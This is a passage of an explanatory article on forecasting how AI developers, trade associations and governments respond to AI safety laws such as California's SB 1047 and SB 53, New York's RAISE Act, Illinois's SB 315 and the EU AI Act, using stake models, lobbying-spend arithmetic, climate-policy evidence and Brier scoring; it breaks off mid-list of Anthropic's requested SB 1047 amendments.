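# Forecasting how AI developers and other stakeholders respond to safety regulation

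## What a forecast of resistance has to predict

Forecasting responses to AI safety regulation means estimating, before a rule takes effect, what the organisations it affects will do about it. Politicians and lobbyists do this by instinct, and political scientists have built formal models of it, mostly for other kinds of policy. The responses to California's SB 53 illustrate what there is to estimate. The bill, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Shortly before it passed, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported it, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the trade association TechNet had taken the position "oppose unless amended", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the committee's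 list of positions.

Sorting these organisations into supporters and opponents discards the useful information. TechNet used a label that in effect offers to reconsider its opposition if the text is changed, whereas the Leadership Group made no such offer. OpenAI, Google and Meta may be absent because they were indifferent or because a trade association was acting for them.

### Stakeholders and their responses

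A stakeholder is any organisation or group that a rule affects and that can try to influence it. Stakeholders include frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), their investors, chipmakers, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups. The more than fifty registered supporters of SB 53 included the state labour federation, the University of California and only one frontier developer.

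A forecast of resistance has to cover governments as well as companies, because a government can be the stakeholder that matters most, as the White House was in Utah. In February 2026 it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a transparency bill by a Republican legislator. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

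A response is whatever a stakeholder does about a proposed rule. Responses run, very roughly, from cheap to expensive.

A company can easily endorse a rule when it already does most of what the rule demands. Anthropic wrote in its letter on SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A company that supports regulation more strongly can draft its own rule. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it gave members of Congress a federal bill that would also override some state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Staying silent is even easier than endorsing a rule, but the company gives up a chance to shape the text. Silence is also hard to interpret. Microsoft was officially neutral on SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, yet one of its lobbyists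 told The Nation (2024) that the company preferred a national law.

Organisations also request amendments. California's legislature records these requests under two main labels, "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended", which differ in the organisation's position if legislators don't make the changes. The requests can be specific. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) jointly asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation of SB 53 and objected to whistleblower rules for a single industry.

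In open opposition, an organisation publicly rejects a bill as a whole. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix SB 1047. A year later, the Chamber asked for changes to SB 53. It may not have changed its mind about regulation, since SB 53 was far narrower.

A company can also oppose a bill through its trade associations. Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act, another frontier safety bill, through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, according to a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The ranking of responses by their burden on the company is least certain here. Working through an association requires dues and some agreement among members, but it protects the company's reputation, so a consumer brand may find it less burdensome than opposing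 the bill in its own name.

Spending on elections is a larger commitment. In August 2025 Meta launched a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another super PAC, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

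Once a rule is law, a company can sue. Industry groups sometimes signal a legal challenge early. In March 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Where a code is voluntary, a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. A company can also threaten to withdraw a product, but carrying out the threat is expensive because the company loses customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU over its AI Act, then took it back within days. Threats and withdrawals therefore need separate forecasts.

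### Position, effort, channel and content

"How will the industry react?" combines four questions: what position a stakeholder will take, how much effort it will put in, which channel it will use, and what the final law will contain.

Position is the easiest to check, because organisations file it. Effort can be measured in money and staff time, and it can differ widely between two organisations with the same position, which a forecast of position alone would miss. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on digital advertisements against AB 1064, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. Another group that opposed the bill spent over $50,000 in three months on advertisements about California politics, more than two dozen of which attacked AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

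Even careful observers have trouble deciding when to attribute a trade group's position to its members. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Google recorded that TechNet, which represents Google, opposed SB 53. The Institute gave Meta "no public stance" on the same bill, although CCIA, which it counted as speaking for Meta in New York, was also asking California for changes to SB 53. Whether Meta resisted the bill depends on whether a trade group's lobbying counts as its members' own, and a forecaster has to choose a rule before the event.

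A forecast can get a stakeholder's position right and the law's content wrong, because the final content depends on every stakeholder at once and on legislators with aims of their own. In 2025, California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to address opposition. A forecaster who used that episode to predict what would happen to the audit rule in Illinois's SB 315 the following spring would have expected TechNet to object and legislators to drop the rule. TechNet's representative did speak against the bill in committee on May 20, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) confirms. But legislators kept the rule, and the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety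 Law*. One likely reason the rule survived is that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so TechNet was not speaking for a united industry.

Different people need different forecasts. A legislator drafting a bill needs to know which concession would win over which opponent. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED that he had changed SB 1047 largely to improve its chances with lawmakers and the governor, but would not accept amendments that made it weak. Companies forecast each other's responses. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic predicted that cutting SB 1047 down to what it called the "safety core" could broaden support for it. Advocates with small budgets care more about how much effort opponents will make and through which channels, because they have to decide where to counter the other side's spending. Researchers mostly want past cases to test a model on.

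### Positions on a scale

Formal models represent possible rules as numbers on a scale. On a scale of stringency, 0 could be no rule and 100 a licence that a developer must obtain before training a model. A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, as in SB 53, might sit at 25, and similar duties with Illinois's yearly audit at 40. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to build in a full shutdown before training began. It might sit at 65. These placements are rough judgements, and another analyst could fairly move any of them by ten points.

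A stakeholder's ideal point is the outcome it would choose if it could decide alone. Its stated position is what it says it wants. The two can differ for tactical reasons. For example, a developer whose ideal point is 20 may ask for 10 in the hope of settling near 20. Support for one rule also doesn't imply support for a stricter one. OpenAI backed yearly audits in Illinois, but it and Google disagreed with Anthropic over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

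The fallback outcome is what happens if the rule fails. That might be no rule, another state's rule or a national law. A stakeholder's stake is the difference between its payoff under the rule and its payoff under the fallback outcome it expects. Suppose that a developer's payoff is simply minus the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. With an ideal point of 20, a bill at 30 and a fallback outcome at F, the stake is

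−|30 − 20| − (−|F − 20|) = |F − 20| − 10.

If the developer expects no rule without the bill (F = 0), its stake is +10 and it gains from the bill. If it has the same preferences and faces the same bill, but expects a mild national law at 15 that blocks the states from making their own rules, its stake is −5 and it has a reason to resist.

Lawyers call such blocking preemption, and its prospects change quickly. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new audit and reporting duties on AI developers. In November, one of its sponsors published a revised outline that would leave stricter state laws in place, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress the same month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A developer that fought a state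 bill in the summer because it expected a weak national law probably had less reason to fight it by December.

A forecast also needs to estimate each stakeholder's salience and capability. Salience is how much of its attention and effort the stakeholder gives to the issue. Capability, which some authors call clout or power, is the most influence it could exert. A list of opponents doesn't show either. In June 2024 the opponents of SB 1047 included TechNet, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, all under the same heading in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Frontier AI was probably a low priority for the barricade association. In Utah, by contrast, the White House sent only one short letter but had a great deal of capability.

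A single scale from 0 to 100 also can't represent some combinations of views. The trade groups wanted a lighter law than SB 53, but one of their complaints was that it exempted small developers whose models might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, that is a request for wider coverage, and no single point on the scale captures both positions.

### How a state bill becomes law

A forecast needs a date and an official record to check it against, and the legislative process supplies both. In California, and with variations in other states, a bill starts in one house, where committees on its subject hear it. A few witnesses testify, and then anyone may state their name, organisation and position on the bill. At SB 53's last hearing, the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*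 (2025).

Bills that would cost the state money also go to an appropriations committee. The committee holds the expensive ones in a "suspense file" and decides on them all at once. SB 1047 had to pass this step in August 2024, as LAist reported. The full house then votes, and the second house goes through the same steps. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote on it again. The governor can sign the bill or veto it, and the legislature can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

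| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate floor | May 21, 32–1 | May 28, 37–0 |
| Assembly policy committees | June 18 and July 2 | July, then again on September 11 |
| Assembly floor | August 28 | September 12, 45–7 |
| Senate vote on the changed text | August 29 | mid-September |
| Governor | vetoed September 29 | signed September 29 |

Late amendments can leave the recorded positions on a bill out of date. SB 53 went back to committee on September 11 because legislators had rewritten much of it on the Assembly floor the week before, and the committee's staff warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions. Official lists can also disagree. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), with positions verified on September 9, lists TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Commerce under "opposition" and omits Anthropic. The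 Assembly committee's list for the hearing two days later has the three groups under "oppose unless amended" and Anthropic in support. A question such as "Will TechNet oppose SB 53?" therefore has no clear answer until the forecaster names the document and date that will settle it.

### The Brier score

Once a question has a definite yes or no answer, the usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

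- A forecast of 0.8 that comes true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecast of 0.8 that fails scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who says 0.8 each time and is right eight times in ten averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 0.95 each time to sound sure would have worsened that average to about 0.18. In general, when an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

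The Brier score doesn't adjust for how hard the questions were. A forecaster who gives a 0.95 probability that TechNet will object to each new audit requirement may get an excellent average, while one who honestly tries to predict whether the audits will survive could easily score worse than 0.25. So Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

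## What gives a developer a reason to resist or support a rule

A developer's stake in a rule is the difference between its payoff under the rule and its payoff under the fallback outcome. Someone who knew both payoffs in dollars could work out which side the developer should take and roughly how hard it should fight. Outsiders rarely know either figure, but they can list the factors that affect the stake and work out whether each one favors support or resistance. Eight drivers account for most of the stake: compliance cost, delay to releases, legal liability, the effect on rivals, the fallback outcome, reputation, investors' interests, and founders' beliefs about risk. Each driver has to yield a prediction that could turn out false, because a driver that can explain any response doesn't help forecast one.

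### Costs to the developer itself

Compliance cost covers the staff, tests, audits and paperwork that a rule requires. Only the extra cost matters, so a company that already does what the rule demands would have to spend little more. *Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) found this among US oil and gas companies, based on 71 confidential interviews about federal limits on methane leaks. One trade association official said that large companies found the limits "an easy thing to support because they were already doing it". Anthropic gave a similar reason for endorsing SB 53.

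Developers whose existing practices come closest to a rule can be expected to resist it least. Evidence against this prediction would include a developer that fought requirements it already met, or one that endorsed a rule even though it had to build a safety team from nothing. Resistance also depends on whether a company can absorb the cost of complying. Genovese (2019) argues that pollution costs shape an industry's view of climate agreements mainly when the industry is exposed to foreign trade, because its firms are then less able to absorb the cost of regulation. An AI developer in a price war may be similarly constrained.

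Delay can cost a developer far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion in profit over a year, or about $5.5m a day, before a better model replaces it. If a rule delays the launch by 30 days and the replacement still arrives on the same date, the developer loses about $164m. It loses less if its rivals have to wait too, since customers then keep paying for older models. Developers are therefore likely to resist approval before release more than reporting afterwards, and those about to launch a model are likely to resist most. If a developer fought a reporting duty as hard as a licensing requirement, that would be evidence against this prediction. Climate research doesn't help much here, because a carbon price doesn't delay product launches.

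Legal liability exposes a developer to a small chance of a large loss. A 2% chance of a $2 billion judgment is an expected cost of $40 million. Rich developers have more to lose from liability than poor ones, because a developer can't pay out more than it owns. If liability drives a large developer's opposition to a rule, that opposition should soften when legislators remove the liability clause. But legislators tend to change several clauses at once, so it is usually hard to tell which change made the difference.

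### Rules that hurt rivals more

A rule can raise a company's costs and still make it richer. Suppose that a rule imposes a fixed cost of $10m on each of two developers, one large and one small. The small developer can't afford it and leaves the market. The large one takes over its customers and gains $15m of profit. If the fallback outcome is no rule, the large developer's stake is

$15m − $10m = +$5m,

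so it has a mild reason to support the rule. Now add the $40m of expected liability. The stake becomes −$35m and the developer has a strong reason to resist, although the rule still removes its competitor. Someone who looked only at the effect on rivals would have predicted the wrong side.

The idea that companies may welcome regulation is usually traced to the economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his 1971 article disputed the view that governments regulate only to serve the public by correcting market failures. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on an industry's product, but one essay in ProMarket still lists "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses, because the phrase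 claims too much.

Another economist, Sam Peltzman, defends a softer version, in which a rule can make people safer and reduce competition at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view. His examples include the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make US banks safer. As in the $10m example, the reforms came with high fixed costs, and many smaller banks left the market.

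Stigler's argument is popular in AI policy, where people often accuse large developers of wanting licences to shut out newcomers. Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules or no rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about what could go wrong if industry gained too much influence over US policy. Most feared those outcomes, rather than strict rules that protected incumbents. The interviews took place in early 2024, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The findings therefore show what informed outsiders expected, which is weaker evidence than the companies' own calculations would be.

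The large developer can gain even if the small rival stays in the market. In the 1980s the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a cost increase that hurts its competitors more. Seeking such an increase is known as raising rivals' costs. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard builds on their work to explain why some companies lobby for climate laws that raise their own production costs.

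In Kennard's simplest model, two companies sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Regulation adds c₁ to the first company's cost per unit and c₂ to its rival's. The first company's profit is then

(α − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9,

where α is the price at which nobody would buy. The company loses twice from each dollar on its own cost and gains once from each dollar on its rival's. It therefore profits from regulation only if c₂ is more than twice c₁.

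If α = 100, each company earns 100² / 9, or about 1,111, without regulation. If regulation adds 4 to the first company's unit cost and 10 to its rival's, the first company's profit rises to about 1,156. If it adds 6 and 10, the first company's profit falls to about 1,067. So a company with a clear cost advantage can still have good reason to oppose the rule, and a forecaster can't tell which side a developer would take just from knowing that it would comply more cheaply than its competitor.

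A company needs a larger cost advantage before it supports a rule if it has foreign competitors that don't have to comply. In Kennard's extension of the model, a company with one domestic rival and two exempt foreign ones needs a fourfold cost advantage, rather than a twofold one, before it supports the rule.

Kennard then tested the idea on a bill to cap US carbon emissions, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and stalled in the Senate. The data covered publicly traded US companies, a few of which both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated which companies would face high costs by checking whether the places where they were located had coal reserves or relied on coal for electricity. A company was more likely to lobby for the bill if a larger share of its competitors were in coal areas. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised the probability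 of supportive lobbying by about 70% relative to the base rate. The company's own location made no statistically significant difference.

These are correlations, as Kennard acknowledges, and a company's address is a crude measure of its costs. But individual cases fit the pattern. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had contracts to run most of its smelting on hydroelectric power, campaigned for the bill. Noranda, a competitor whose only smelter depended on coal power, threatened to move to Mexico. Xcel Energy, a Colorado utility, opposed a renewable energy standard in 2004. It then found that the standard hurt its competitors' older gas plants much more than its own, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

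Guosong Xu argues that environmentally friendly companies donate to legislators who oppose climate action, because doing so increases the companies' value. This is some evidence against the view that companies with low compliance costs want strict rules, since we would expect such companies to donate to politicians who favour those rules.

We would expect an AI developer to support a rule that costs its competitors much more than it costs the developer, and to lose interest if legislators exempt those competitors. If the developer still supports the rule after the exemption, the effect on competitors was probably not its reason.

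### The fallback outcome and hedging

The large developer in the example had a stake of −$35m because the fallback outcome was no rule at all. Suppose instead that, if the bill fails, a stricter law will follow that would cost it $60m. Its stake in the bill is then

−$35m − (−$60m) = +$25m.

If the developer assigns probability q to the stricter law, its stake is −$35m + q × $60m, which is positive once q exceeds about 58%. The developer can therefore move from opposing the rule to supporting it just because it comes to think the stricter law is more likely.

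*Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) sorts corporate strategies in a similar way, using the making of the EU's emissions trading scheme as its case. Companies that would lose from a policy oppose it when they feel little pressure for regulation. When the pressure is high, they hedge by backing a moderate version to avoid something worse. Companies that would benefit from a policy support it when the pressure is high. When it is low, they tend to stay out, since speaking up would lose them political goodwill for a small chance of success. Some silent companies may therefore be potential supporters.

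Drahos's study of methane limits is useful because the rules stayed broadly the same while the politics changed. Under President Obama, the oil and gas industry's trade associations and more than thirty companies opposed federal limits or argued for weaker ones. A few companies favoured the limits in private, but none said so in public. When the Trump administration moved to scrap the limits, twelve companies, including ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, publicly supported them. Under President Biden, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, also supported federal regulation.

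By the time the industry split, detecting and fixing leaks had become cheaper, some companies had already cut their emissions, and states were writing their own rules. Dominion Energy, which ran interstate pipelines, said in 2019 that it preferred a consistent national standard to rules that varied from state to state. AI developers that ask for a single federal law make the same argument, though they may want either a national standard or a way to get rid of state rules.

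The interviews also showed that oil executives feared supporting any rule would lead to more rules, a cost that the arithmetic above leaves out. One of them called the first limits "the camel's nose under the tent". If a developer thinks that passing a mild bill creates a 20% chance of a later law costing it $100m, it should subtract another $20m from its payoff under the bill. This fear could explain why a company would fight a rule that costs it almost nothing.

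If the fallback outcome matters this much, developers' positions should change when the likely fallback changes. Developers should become more supportive of a moderate state bill when a stricter one gains ground, and less supportive when Congress looks likely to block state laws. If a developer's position didn't change after a sharp shift of this kind, it probably wasn't based on the fallback outcome.

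### Reputation, investors and founders' beliefs

Companies care what customers and employees think of them. A rule may improve a whole industry's reputation by forcing its worst members to behave better, and a company may look good for supporting the rule or bad for opposing it. Drahos found both effects among oil companies, some of which believed a better reputation would help them recruit staff and raise capital.

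AI developers probably have a stronger reason to protect their reputation when hiring than when selling, since a small number of researchers can choose between employers and some of them care a great deal about safety. A developer that depends on these researchers will probably avoid opposing a safety bill in its own name. It may still oppose the bill through a trade association, so reputation is better for predicting how a developer will resist than whether it will. This prediction would look weak if several developers openly attacked popular safety bills and had no more trouble hiring or selling than before.

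Reputation among other companies also matters. Oil companies that broke with their trade associations risked losing influence over the associations' other positions, and an official at one company described efforts to isolate and silence dissenters. Drahos counts a silent company as sharing its trade association's position, while acknowledging that this may not be what the company really wants. A forecaster could apply the same rule to AI companies such as Google and Meta, which were missing from the list of positions on SB 53.

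Investors can push a developer to support a rule or to resist it. In the methane case they pressed companies to accept regulation, partly through shareholder resolutions and votes on board members. AI investors may have different interests. Training frontier models takes enormous amounts of outside capital, and the people who provide it want growth. A venture capital firm with stakes in many young AI companies also has reason to resist costs that fall on all of them, whatever any single developer prefers. If investors have this influence, a developer about to raise money will avoid positions that its likely investors dislike. If two developers share a large investor but take opposite positions, that would suggest investors don't decide which side a developer takes.

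Founders' beliefs are the hardest driver to test. Some people who run AI companies say that the technology could cause a catastrophe. If they mean it, they should support some rules that cost them money and give them no advantage over rivals. If a founder backs safety rules only while they are cheap, compliance cost is enough to explain the support. But a forecaster can use sincere belief to explain any support that the other drivers don't. The forecaster can avoid this by writing down what the founders believe before the bill appears, preferably based on what they said or did when they had less to lose.

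Some evidence from climate policy suggests that directors influence how a company responds to regulation. In *Across the Boards*, Lerner and Osgood map the directors that US public companies share. They argue that boards learn from other companies' choices and experiences when deciding how to engage with climate policy. If AI is similar, knowing which directors two developers share might help a forecaster, though with so few frontier developers, any pattern would be hard to distinguish from chance.

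### Whether the climate findings carry over to AI

The clearest difference is the type of cost. A carbon price adds to the cost of every tonne of aluminium, and Kennard's result depends on this, because companies with higher unit costs produce less and lose customers. Safety plans, audits and pre-release tests cost about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this gives a competitor no reason to raise its price, so it helps the large developer only if the competitor leaves the market or never enters.

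Exemptions further weaken the motive of raising rivals' costs. SB 53 exempted small developers, so it could hardly have driven them out of the market. This motive is therefore probably a minor reason to support transparency laws like SB 53. It is a more plausible reason to support rules whose cost grows with use, such as a duty to monitor what each user does, or a licence that every developer needs.

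It is also unclear which foreign competitors count as exempt. A steel importer can avoid a domestic carbon price, but a state can apply its AI law to any company that offers a model to its residents, wherever the company is based. Enforcing the law is harder, particularly when anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. A developer that thinks its foreign rivals will ignore the rule has reason to treat them as exempt.

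Kennard's main samples contained 2,722 and 531 companies, and public maps of coal use gave at least a rough idea of their costs. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and there is no comparable map of what each would pay to comply with an AI law, so the twofold threshold can't be tested on AI in the same way. It is best treated as a warning that a small cost advantage is not enough.

Hedging applies better to AI developers, since it depends on what a company expects governments to do and not on what it sells. The finding that companies accept rules they already follow also applies better. Both are reasons to forecast each developer's response separately, because companies in an industry that looks united may have quite different stakes.

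### What businesses told the EU in 2020

The best systematic evidence on AI itself comes from *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023). It studies a public consultation that the European Commission held from February to June 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The consultation drew 1,216 responses, and 505 remained after the researchers removed those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who gave no identity.

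Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as danger to safety and discrimination, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They used the same scale to rate six possible mandatory requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. The researchers averaged the six concern ratings into a concern score and the six requirement ratings into a stringency score.

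| Type of organisation | Submissions | Concern about AI | Stringency of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, as the theory predicts. But 4.18 is a long way above the middle of the scale, and the gap between businesses and NGOs is only about half a point. Knowing an organisation's type explained 18% of the variation in stringency scores, so most of the disagreement had other sources. Technology companies did not differ reliably from other businesses on stringency. (The text of the article gives them the slightly lower score, while the labels in its appendix imply the reverse.)

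The gap between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The predicted stringency score for a business fell from about 4.4 in countries at the bottom of a 0-to-10 index of commercial strength to 4.1 in those at the top. Tallberg and colleagues take this as support for their theory that companies with more to gain from AI want more freedom. The widening was statistically significant at the 5% level for concern about AI but not for stringency, so the evidence on stringency is weaker.

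The larger problem is that nearly everyone scored near the top. Respondents could call human oversight "very important" without giving anything up, because no question made them choose between oversight and, say, a faster release. Some businesses may also have been hedging, since the Commission had already published its options for regulation. The written comments are more informative. CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". That fits the idea that companies can accept requirements in general and still fight one expensive clause.

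These data are also old, since the organisations answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released and had seen nothing like today's frontier models. The results are a reasonable guide to how businesses differ from NGOs, but they can't show how frontier developers differ from one another.

### How much an opponent spends

A stake should predict effort as well as position. Suppose that a rule will pass with probability p and would cost a developer S dollars. If the developer spends e dollars against the rule, it cuts the probability by k√e, where k measures how effective its money is. The square root builds in diminishing returns, so that four times the spending has only twice the effect. The developer wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

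(p − k√e)S + e.

It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when kS / (2√e) = 1, which gives

e = (kS / 2)².

With a stake of $200m and k = 0.00002, the developer does best by spending 2,000², or $4m. This cuts the probability of passage by 0.00002 × 2,000 = 0.04, or four percentage points, which is worth $8m to the developer, twice what it spends.

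Because the best spending rises with the square of the stake, doubling the stake to $400m quadruples the best spending to $16m. A forecaster who gets the stake wrong by a factor of two will get the spending wrong by a factor of four, even if they correctly predict which side the developer takes. An error in k has the same effect, and k is harder to estimate than the stake.

The formula also gives the same answer for a bill that is almost certain to pass as for one that could go either way, because p drops out. That is hard to believe, since money probably has most effect on close votes. The formula leaves out spending by the other side and treats the bill's text as fixed, although much lobbying aims to change a clause. It doesn't suit election spending either, because a super PAC that helps elect a friendly legislator may affect dozens of bills, and the relevant stake is the total across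 all of them. The $4m therefore illustrates how effort should grow with the stake, and is not an estimate for any real developer.

Free riding changes the result most. If twenty developers would each lose $10m, instead of one losing $200m, the total loss is the same, but each company benefits from the others' spending and counts only its own loss when deciding whether to spend more. No company has a reason to contribute once the group's total reaches (0.00002 × $10m / 2)², or $10,000. That is one four-hundredth of what the single developer would spend, and it cuts the probability of passage by only 0.2 percentage points.

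The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Stigler drew on this argument to explain why producers usually beat consumers in fights over regulation (ProMarket, 2021). Frontier developers are few and have a lot at stake, so they should find it easy to organise when they agree. The public that a safety rule protects should find it harder, because it is made up of many people who each have little at stake. In practice, groups organise better than Olson's argument implies, because trade associations collect dues and donors pay for advocacy. It is therefore worth checking whether an association already exists before forecasting that many small companies will do nothing.

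Lobbying also has fixed costs, such as hiring a lobbyist and paying lawyers to read the bill. With the same k, a company with a $20m stake would ideally spend $40,000 and come out $40,000 ahead. If it had to pay $100,000 to get started, it would not lobby. Kennard shows that when a politician has little interest in regulation, a fixed cost can stop a company that would gain from the rule from lobbying for it, while its high-cost competitor still lobbies against it.

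## How AI developers responded to safety laws, 2023 to 2026

Five frontier developers have a large enough public record on AI safety laws to compare: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The table gives each company's own position and adds that of a trade association or an executive where the company said little. Many entries up to November 2025 follow the Future of Life Institute's comparison, and later ones come mostly from company statements and news reports.

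| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (lobbying to 2023) | not known | lobbied for weaker rules | lobbied for weaker rules | lobbied for weaker rules | not known |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | signed | signed | signed | refused | signed one chapter |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | "support if amended", then cautiously favourable | opposed | opposed | opposed | Musk supported it |
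| California SB 53 (2025) | supported | asked for another way to comply | not known; TechNet wanted changes | gave it qualified praise after it passed; CCIA had wanted changes | not known |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | not known; a co-founder criticised it | praised it after it became law | not known; a trade group opposed it | opposed through trade groups | not known |
| Federal preemption | opposed in 2025; proposed a limited version in 2026 | supported | supported | supported | not known |
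| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | opposed | supported, then disowned the liability shield | not known | not known | not known |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | supported | supported | not known; TechNet objected | not known | not known |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | not known | not known | not known | not known | not known |

The company's own position is unknown in 19 of the 45 cells. The gaps in the bottom row matter especially because both bills concern outside checks on AI. SB 813 would have private bodies certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. Positions on children's safety can be easier to find. For instance, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom in August that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots.

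### The EU's AI Act and its code

OpenAI, Google and Meta tried to narrow the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it. OpenAI argued that general models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google wanted the rules to target applications instead of the underlying models, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems.

After the EU AI Act became law in 2024, outside experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to comply with it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

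OpenAI and Google signed the code of practice for the EU AI Act, a law they had lobbied to weaken. They could have done this without changing their minds about the law, because by 2025 it was binding and a company that didn't sign had to prove its compliance some other way. If, for example, following the code cost $10m and the other route cost $14m, a company should sign even if it would pay to have the Act abolished. Signing is therefore poor evidence that a company wanted the law, and Meta's refusal to sign isn't evidence that it planned to break it.

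### SB 1047 and Anthropic's change of position

SB 1047 was the strictest of the US bills in the table. The early August 2024 version would have required developers of the most expensive models to undergo audits and give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to help write and enforce the standards. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train or $10m to fine-tune, which its author said would exempt most startups (Ghaffary, 2024). Critics that had registered lobbyists on the bill included OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz (Ghaffary, 2024).

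In July 2024 Anthropic told the Assembly that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the amendments it requested. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials were likely to require the wrong ones.

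It proposed a trade. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate the contents. If a catastrophe then happened and a poor plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic also asked legislators to

- abolish the Frontier Model Division
- allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours
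- remove rules on the pricing of computing power and on identity checks for large cloud customers
- limit whistleblower protection to a developer's own employees, and to false statements about its safety plan or failures to follow it
- let a court order a dangerous model into secure storage, where the bill would have had the developer delete it.

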